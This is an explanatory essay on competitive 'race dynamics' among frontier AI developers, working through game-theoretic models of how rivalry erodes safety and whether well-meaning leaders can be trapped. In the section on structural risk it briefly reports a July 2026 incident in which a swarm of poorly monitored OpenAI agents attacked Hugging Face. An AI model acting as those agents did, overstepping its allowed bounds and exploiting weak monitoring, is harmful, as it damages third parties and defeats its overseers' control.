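# Good people and bad incentives in the race to build advanced AI

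## The argument and the background it needs

Several leaders of the top artificial intelligence (AI) companies say that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest, called within hours of each other for limits on AI development, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Both companies are also racing to build the systems those limits would cover. A common explanation is that a company that slows down alone falls behind, so well-meaning leaders race much as cynical ones would. This competitive pressure, in which each developer's speed pushes the others to go faster or spend less on safety, is usually called *race dynamics*.

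The competitors are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the leading American developers. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are trying to catch up with them. These companies compete for customers, researchers, specialised chips for training models, and capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). They also compete for influence over the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, regards the companies' calls for regulation as requests for the state to protect the leading firms from competition, as the Hindustan Times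 reported in *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

### Two games

The explanation is usually stated in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game later known as the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, two AI developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers measure how much each developer's leaders like the result, with A's first and B's second. They cover everything those leaders care about, including public safety and profit.

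| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Trusting B to slow doesn't change A's best choice. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. Slowing is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will slow.

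If each 4 becomes a 2, racing ahead alone is worse than slowing together. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, and slowing is still worth 3*p*, so A should slow whenever it thinks the chance that B will slow is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does, and defects only for fear that the other will defect. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. The game has two stable results, one where both slow and one where both race, and the players' expectations of each other decide which one they get.

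The two games have different remedies. In the assurance game, reliable news that B is slowing is enough to make A slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still does best by racing after hearing that news, so A will slow only if something changes the payoffs, such as a law with penalties.

Which game the AI companies are in is less clear than people tend to assume. Martin writes that they see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but he says neither wants to slow without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which fits the assurance game at least as well. The same is true of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's complaint, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They add that they want many companies to succeed and do not want a race with a sole winner. Taken at face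 value, this means they value winning alone at 2, not 4. But a developer that secretly preferred to win alone would have good reason to publish the same words, hoping that a more trusting rival would slow first.

Both games leave out a great deal. The real race has more than two developers, who make decisions repeatedly and can each see part of what the others are doing. Formal models of AI races include some of these features.

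### Where the idea comes from

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He borrowed Moloch, a god who demands the sacrifice of children, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used him as a name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. One of his examples has a thousand fish farms on a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. If one farmer switches his off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter, however many others have already done so, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. A farmer who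 is short of money can start it without being greedy. Alexander did not think such races always run to the end, because spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination hold them back.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, both political scientists, brought a related idea into AI policy in "Thinking About Risks From AI" (2019). Discussion at the time sorted the dangers into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way that its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk: harm that arises from the way a technology and its surroundings shape people's incentives, even if nobody is malicious and no single mistake explains the result. The difference shows up in a case like that of July 2026, when a swarm of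 OpenAI's agents, which the Hindustan Times calls poorly monitored, attacked the software company Hugging Face. Someone studying it as an accident would look for the fault in the containment. Someone studying it structurally would ask why a company was running such agents with thin monitoring, and whether its rivals were under pressure to do the same. (The answer might turn out to be ordinary carelessness. A structural question doesn't guarantee a structural answer.)

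### The argument in four premises

Two terms need narrow definitions, or the argument becomes true or false by wordplay. A *good individual* is someone who sincerely gives great weight to everyone's interests, though they may still be timid, overconfident or wrong about the facts. A *bad outcome* is one that the participants themselves rank below an alternative that was available to them, as both developers in the table rank 1, 1 below 3, 3. This definition doesn't require settling how dangerous AI is. Under it, if every leader sincerely thought racing was best and it then went badly, the result would be a shared error rather than a trap.

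The argument then runs:

1. Most leaders of frontier developers would prefer that everyone went slower.
2. A developer that slows alone loses ground.
3. Competition changes or replaces the people who would slow anyway.
4. A lone slowdown barely alters what the industry builds, or when.

Conclusion: incentives set the pace of AI development, and the character of the people in charge does not.

The evidence that AI leaders share a preference for going slower is mostly their own statements, which go back to at least 2023. That year, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a collective agreement to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. In September 2026 Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as The Times of Israel reported in *The problem with slowing down AI*. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that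 the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. This is decent evidence that they are sincere, at least about the danger, although some critics treat the warnings as marketing.

How much slower they want to go is a separate question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks for *pacing*, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which would not apply if they paused too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz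 asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. So the premise looks fairly well supported for a moderate slowdown but doubtful for a full stop.

It is easier to believe that a company loses ground if it slows down alone. When Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, he called it "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times reported. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. OpenAI likewise attributes "a real competitive cost" to its own pause in September. But both companies look better the more they have sacrificed, and neither has put a number on the loss.

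The loss also depends on how a company slows down. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a developer that stops capability research on its own, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. This plan limits how much ground the company risks losing and gives its rivals a reason to respond. Irving is answering a post by Alexander, which he thinks oversimplifies the game theory. He argues that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause is not strictly easier than convincing them to pause, because a conditional agreement requires them to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do. Sacks objects more bluntly that labs wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. He is right that nothing forbids it, but the premise is about what a lab loses by slowing down.

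The third premise combines two mechanisms. Competitive pressure may change how people act, or it may push them out and leave the field to others. OpenAI is the usual example. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they trusted that structure more than the for-profit setting of Google's lab. In May 2024, Jan Leike, a safety researcher who was leaving the company, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) gives another account of the shift, in which OpenAI decided that the best way to make the technology safe was to release it widely and early so that people could find its flaws. A leader who gives in to pressure and one who has changed his mind can look the same from outside, and one company's history isn't enough evidence to tell them apart.

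The fourth premise concerns *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if one person or firm did not. Martin reports "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if someone can invent a technology, sooner or later someone will. That might well be true over decades without being a good guide to the next two years, the period that pacing is supposed to affect. Amodei's admission that being ahead "also accelerates the field" is a further problem for the premise. If a leading company speeds up its rivals by leading, it should slow them at least somewhat by holding back, so a lone slowdown does alter the timing.

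### Three conclusions of different strength

The claim "Incentives set the pace, not character" can mean at least three things, and people often defend the weakest version, then argue as if they had established the strongest.

The *possibility claim* is that well-meaning people can jointly produce an outcome that all of them think bad. It needs only the first two premises, plus some reason to think that the leaders' good motives don't remove the trap by changing their payoffs. Because it is only about what can happen, a sound model or one well-documented case would establish it. Refuting it would require showing that people who give real weight to everyone's interests always reach the better result.

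The *insufficiency claim* is that good character in the people in charge is not enough to prevent the bad outcome. The relevant evidence is whether leaders who wanted to hold back, and had the power to do so, gave way, lost their jobs, or held back while the rest of the industry carried on. Cases in which conscience restrained a whole competitive industry without the help of a law or agreement would count against the claim.

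The *irrelevance claim*, that the outcome would be much the same whoever was in charge, goes much further. It requires all four premises in a strong form, and it also requires that character make no difference in other ways, such as how carefully a company tests its models or whether it lobbies for or against rules. The natural test is to compare companies, or one company before and after a change of leader, under similar competitive pressure. A large and lasting difference in behaviour would be strong evidence against the claim, provided that it also affected the outcome and rivals didn't cancel it out.

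Amodei has to reject irrelevance, since he founded Anthropic on the bet that the industry would be less dangerous with it than without it. He writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes close to the opposite view in his answer to Alexander, who had argued against telling safety-minded companies to stop alone while their rivals carry on. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a reply quoted by Ben Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Failing both, he wants to keep open the option that those companies build a lead and use it to work on safety. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compared this with an openly domineering plan to get to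 powerful AI first and concluded that functionally the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks good intentions make racing harmless, but it supports irrelevance less than it seems to, because both plans recommend racing. The comparison doesn't show whether good people choose to race as often as bad ones, or whether they would use a lead in the same way.

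Even if the irrelevance claim is true, it holds only under current incentives. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. With no new safeguards, competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, that chance fell to between 5% and 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are averages of expert belief, not measured frequencies. Still, the panel seems to have thought policy could change race dynamics.

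## How a race can leave every developer worse off

The second premise is that a developer that slows down alone loses ground. This would matter less if the developer could keep most of its precautions and still stay ahead. Since 2013, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of AI races to work out how much safety competitors would give up, and under what conditions. These models show what follows if developers have certain aims and face certain odds, but they don't measure the real industry. Several of the differences between their results stem from different assumptions about who is harmed when something goes wrong.

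### How much safety a lead can buy

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

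A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much to it. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays when

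*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*. If it tries for more, the second team gets ahead by taking fewer precautions, the leader cuts its own to retake the lead, and this continues until the second team no longer gains by cutting further. When *D*/*e* is above 1, the leader can maintain complete safety. This matches the formula in the report.

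With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. At *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.2. At *e* = 0.1, it takes every precaution and the risk disappears. The three cases have the same technology and the same lead, and differ only in how the teams feel about each other. The model therefore contradicts the irrelevance claim, although people often cite it as proof that competition leaves developers no choice.

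The formula is less comforting for a well-meaning leader. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but the *e* that matters is the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake. A leader who wouldn't mind losing still ends up at 0.1 if a rival close behind would hate to lose. The pressure comes from the team that is behind, which fits the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where unsafe choices were more closely tied to the state of the competition than to people's attitudes to risk.

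In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, reaches an even starker conclusion by assuming that the least careful developer sets the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Being more careful than that developer lowers the odds of winning without adding any safety. So each developer loosens its restrictions until they all match, even if some value winning more than others. Whether a given level of restrictions can last depends only on the leader who most wants to win. Replacing any other leader with someone gentler would change nothing, provided that the newcomer put at least some value on winning. This is about as close as the models come to the irrelevance claim, though the outcome still depends on one leader's attitude.

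In Polborn's model, if a small technical advantage nearly guarantees victory, all developers drop their restrictions to the minimum, even when each fears catastrophe far more than it values winning. This is rational for each developer because it compares the prize with the *extra* risk it adds by loosening its restrictions a little further. A developer that only catches up with a more reckless rival adds no extra risk.

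### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less about each other. The table below shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from their formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
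|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. A team that can't tell where it stands has no particular reason to think that a small cut in precautions would put it in front. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it knows it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When everyone knows everything, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. (The order of the last two columns can flip when capability matters little and enmity is low.)

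The dangerous knowledge in this model is about how capable a rival is. It differs from the knowledge that makes cooperation possible in the assurance game, which is reliable news about how carefully the rival has decided to proceed. In practice it may be hard to reveal one without the other, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust.

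The table also shows risk rising with the number of teams. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then make a weak and reckless winner less likely, and the risk falls. Polborn's paper goes further, with a two-way race as the worst case as long as the keenest developer fears catastrophe more than it wants the prize. With more developers, a bit more recklessness from one of them is less likely to decide who wins. The gain from that recklessness is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 with two developers and 0.16 with five.

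A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same pool of resources, a larger part of it goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In the 2025 model, the only downside of restrictions was lost competitive strength, so there was no budget to divert from safety.

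The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on how much developers give up to be safe and on whose carelessness causes the disaster. Anyone who argues that more labs mean more danger, or less, is relying on particular assumptions about both.

### When competition erodes care

Airlines compete fiercely and flying is still very safe, so competition alone doesn't make an industry unsafe. In "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield start from the ordinary reasons competing companies have to be careful: customers avoid products that hurt them, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish them. Competition erodes safety where these pressures are weak and the reward for being first is large. With advanced AI, customers often can't judge how safe a system is, much of the harm could fall on people who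 never bought it, and a company couldn't compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield then list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate with its rivals on safety. Each corresponds to one of the numbers in the two-developer game from the previous section:

- High trust: A puts a higher probability *p* on B's slowing.
- Shared upside: the 3 for slowing together is larger.
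- Low exposure: the 0 for slowing alone is larger.
- Low advantage: the 4 for racing alone is smaller.
- Shared downside: the 1 for racing each other is smaller.

Changing the 4 to a 2 lowered advantage, which turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. High trust is the weakest of the five by itself because it doesn't change A's best choice in the original game.

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues dropped the assumption that developers calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), they used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread. A team has to complete *W* rounds of development to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A safe team spends resources on precautions in every round. An unsafe team skips them and goes *v* times as fast, but runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

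When *W* is small, the finish is close, and the final prize matters much more than anything earned along the way. Two unsafe teams finish *v* times sooner than two safe ones, so they earn *v* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Two safe teams therefore do better when *v*(1 − *r*) is below 1. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, two safe teams do better whenever *r* is above about 33%.

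Whether unsafe behaviour spreads also depends on what happens when a safe team meets an unsafe one. The unsafe team finishes first and takes the whole prize if it survives, and the safe team gets nothing either way. Suppose a team is equally likely to face either type. A safe team then gets half a prize from safe opponents and nothing from unsafe ones. An unsafe team gets *v*(1 − *r*) from safe opponents and half of that from unsafe ones. The unsafe team does better on average if the risk *r* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is about 78% when *v* is 1.5.

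In a short race with these numbers, the effect of a rule requiring precautions depends on the level of risk. Below 33%, the teams are better off running the risk, so the rule makes them worse off. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe teams take over even though every team would do better if all were safe, so the rule helps. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without a rule.

In a long race, teams have time to respond to each other's conduct, so reciprocity can more easily sustain safe behavior. Han and colleagues found that under some conditions, teams in long races are more careful than is good for them as a group, and encouraging risk would raise welfare. Whether a safety rule helps or hurts therefore depends on how near the finish is and how large the risk is.

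The 33% figure shouldn't be used to guide policy on catastrophic AI. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues report similar patterns when it also hurts rivals, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Including that harm would make a rule worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

### Can a promise to go slower pay?

When developers can choose how careful to be, one developer's promise to slow down can change how much risk a rival needs to take. Such a promise looks foolish in a prisoner's dilemma only because the choice there is all or nothing, so the rival would take advantage of the promise.

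The numbers from Armstrong and colleagues show how, although they don't consider a leader that can bind itself. Take two teams, a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 0.5. If the leader stays in front, its safety is 0.2, and that is also what the outcome is worth to it. Suppose instead that it commits itself to complete safety and can't go back on this. The second team then wins by setting its safety just below 0.9. The leader loses the race, but the AI now works with a probability of about 90%, which is worth 0.45 to the leader. It has more than doubled its payoff by agreeing to lose, and the second team gains even more. The catch is that the commitment must be real. Once the second team had settled at 0.9, a leader that was free to do so would cut its own safety to 0.99, win, and start the undercutting again. (A third team close behind would also spoil the arrangement by racing the second.)

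Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also list commitment devices among the policies that can help. According to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This can work even if the competitors don't share the firm's values, but they have to believe its commitment, which will be hard if earlier promises of the same kind have lapsed.

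In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and need not reinforce that lab's restraint.

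The figures look more precise than they are. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan tuned the strength of the contest until his labs chose the racing speed he had assumed. His model can therefore show only how strong the contest would have to be for that scenario to make sense. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the others' losses would explain turning down an extra month only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the fear of losing the prize has to account for the rest. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

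The developer that slows down loses ground in each model, which supports the second premise. Its rivals usually react, though, and this complicates the fourth premise, that a lone slowdown barely changes what the industry builds or when.

### Is racing in a racer's own interest?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI developers are in a real race at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play furiously in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling in their horses is not a good enough reason for a city to do the same.

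The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing large risks on other people and giving up on coordination, on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both justifications hold only if racing is each developer's best move. If racing is a shared error and not a trap, in the previous section's terms, then explaining the error might be enough to stop it.

The risk of catastrophe can make a race bad for every developer without giving any of them a reason to drop out. The other main result of the Chicago model is that, above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, three firms race for a prize of 12, with a 50% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 10, whether or not it raced. If there is no disaster, each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning. Racing is therefore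 worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3 to each firm, and all three would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the risk stays at 50%, that firm's expected value falls to −5. Tan (2025) makes a similar argument about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Because all racers would share the ruin, it cancels out when each compares racing with waiting.

The risk cancels out only if a racer's own choice hardly affects it. In the example, if one firm's exit cut the chance of disaster from 50% to below 30%, quitting would be its best move. Grace's metaphor could fit either case. If the soldiers in each horse attack only the city that let them in, she is right that pulling the horse in can be foolish. If they will burn down every city whichever gate they enter, one city gains little by leaving its horse outside while the others pull theirs in. People who fear losing control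 of AI usually have the second kind of disaster in mind, so the reply is a good one against Grace's broadest claim. But it doesn't show that coordination is hopeless, because in the example every firm would prefer an agreement that stopped them all.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out when racing pays and when it doesn't. Most of them work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and some belong to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, concerns two states and not companies. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. If *s* is a state's own safety level and *s′* its rival's (0.85 for racing, 1 for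 pausing), its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*].

Racing makes a state more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of race. The examples below apply their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) at the lower of their two uncertainty levels.

| Kind of race | What happens | Example |
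|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's lead more than catastrophe | Equal states, *C* below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise | Equal states, *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other | Equal states, *C* above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up | One state leads by 0.2, *C* = 2 |

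Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and the trust race is an assurance game. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2, so it takes less fear of catastrophe to make a pause worthwhile. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them. This makes Grace's objection more precise. Whether racing is in a state's interest depends on how bad its leaders think losing control would be compared with winning, and if they think it bad enough, they should stop even if no other state does.

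The model makes a pause look easier than it is, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the race, without risk. A "pause" here is a slower race in which precautions work perfectly. In an actual moratorium, nobody gets the prize while it lasts, and each side has to keep checking that the other isn't building in secret. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state chooses once and acts as a single person. They also argue that the world is moving towards the safer kinds of race, citing open letters, opinion polls and government safety institutes. That is evidence that people worry more about catastrophe, but it is little evidence of whether governments would now give up a lead.

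### Is the pace too fast?

An economist might accept every model so far and still ask what is wrong with the result. Shops that compete on price are also in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would rather that all of them charged more, but each does better by undercutting the others. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and the law forbids the shops from agreeing to raise them. AI developers who want a slower race could similarly just want an easier life. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals, and not purely out of public spirit.

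There is also a credible argument that companies left alone would develop AI too slowly. In "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured only about 2% of the value their innovations created. If AI is similar, developers ignore most of the benefit of developing it sooner, and the race may push them closer to the right speed. "AI Safety and Competition" (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early to gain the advantage of moving first, or to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments, so that too few enter.

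This objection doesn't refute the possibility claim, which is only that the participants can end up with an outcome they all rank below another one. Shops competing to cut prices are trapped in this sense, even though everyone else benefits. But most people who make the argument about AI also claim that the trap is bad for the world, and that claim needs further support. Gan is explicit that his common rule is not a social optimum, since it counts only the labs' gains and losses, not those of customers or anyone else.

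Judging whether the race is too fast requires weighing the benefits that other people would get from earlier AI against the harm they would suffer in a catastrophe, both of which developers ignore. If a catastrophe would be as bad for the public as losing a hundred years of AI's benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Many people in the field think the loss would be far greater, which would lower the threshold further. Someone who thinks the present pace is about right has to believe either that the risk is very low or that a year's delay would barely reduce it. The second belief is not absurd, since a delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

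## Whether people with only good motives can be trapped

In the race models, every developer has its own stake in winning or can ignore what others would lose. This leaves open whether the trap depends on selfishness. If it does, people with only good motives can't be trapped, and putting better people in charge would end the race.

### When concern for others is enough

In the original two-developer game, each side gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose these payoffs cover only what each side gains for itself, and both leaders care as much about the other side's gains as about their own. Each leader then wants the highest total. If B slows, the total is 6 when A slows and 4 when A races. If B races, the total is 4 when A slows and 2 when A races. A should therefore slow whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B.

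Slowing can still be A's better choice even if A cares much less about B's gains than its own. Suppose A gives its own gains a weight of 1 and B's a weight of *w*. If B slows, slowing is worth 3 + 3*w* to A and racing is worth 4. If B races, slowing is worth 4*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*. Slowing is better in both cases when *w* is above one third.

Moderately decent people would therefore escape this version of the trap. But the calculation assumes that both leaders agree on the numbers in the table, and good people can disagree about those.

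### When good people disagree about who is safest

Suppose the leaders of two rival companies care only about what happens to the world. Each sincerely believes their own company is more careful and would use powerful AI better. Each rates the outcome as 10 if their own company leads, 4 if the rival leads, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The two companies agree that the chance of disaster is 10% if both slow, 30% if one races, and 50% if both race. A company that races alone takes the lead, and otherwise each is equally likely to lead. If both slow, A expects 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, where 7 is the average of 10 and 4. The table shows how A rates each result, and B's ratings mirror A's.

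| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| **A races** | 7 | 3.5 |

If B slows, A does better by racing, 7 against 6.3. If B races, A again does better by racing, 3.5 against 2.8. B reasons the same way, so both race and end at 3.5, although both would have preferred 6.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who want nothing for themselves. (In the race model's terms it is an enmity of 0.6, though neither leader bears the other any ill will.)

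The trap disappears if the leaders think a little better of each other. Let *x* be each leader's rating of a world where the rival leads. If the rival slows, slowing is better when 0.9(10 + *x*)/2 is more than 7. If the rival races, slowing is better when 0.7*x* is more than 0.5(10 + *x*)/2. Both conditions hold once *x* is above about 5.6, so each leader only has to think that the rival's lead would be a bit more than half as good as their own.

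The two thresholds coincide because each extra racer adds the same 20 points of risk. If the second racer added only 10 points, a leader who put *x* between 5.6 and 7.5 would slow down or race depending on which the rival did, which would make this an assurance game.

This version of the trap would not catch a leader who accepted the irrelevance claim and thought the outcome would be the same whoever was in charge. That leader would rate both leads at 10 and would slow whatever the rival did, since slowing would be worth 9 and racing 7 if the rival slowed, and 7 and 5 if the rival raced. The trap catches people who think it matters a great deal who builds AI, a belief on which Amodei founded Anthropic.

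Each of the two leaders believes their own company is safer, and at most one of them can be right. Their disagreement isn't surprising, because each knows their own company's precautions in detail and the rival's mainly from what it publishes. Also, someone who thought the rival was safer would probably have gone to work there.

### Moralities that defeat themselves

People who agree on all the facts can still fall into the same trap if their morality gives each of them different people to look after. The best-known treatment is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had.

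In one of Parfit's examples, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Ordinary morality tells parents to put their own children first, so each saves one, and two children live when six could have. Neither parent acts selfishly. Parfit traces the problem to giving anyone priority, and adds that "it makes no difference whether this is given to oneself or others".

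He finds the same structure wherever people owe special duties to someone, as lawyers do to clients and governments to citizens. A chief executive who feels bound to put employees and investors first is in a similar position. American and Chinese officials are too, if they each speed up AI to protect their own people and both populations end up in more danger.

A morality that gives everyone the same aims can't defeat itself in this way. If people's acts together produce the best possible outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so everyone has done what the theory asks. But Parfit points out that following such a theory doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Everyone can be doing the best they can, given what the others are doing, and still end up with a worse outcome than they could have reached together. Two impartial developers could both race because each thinks, correctly,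 that slowing alone would only give the lead to the other at its most reckless.

The leaders who disagree about safety aren't a counterexample to Parfit's proof either. The proof covers people who *successfully* follow the theory, meaning that each does what will in fact turn out best. When two leaders each race because they think their own company is safer, at least one of them has the facts wrong.

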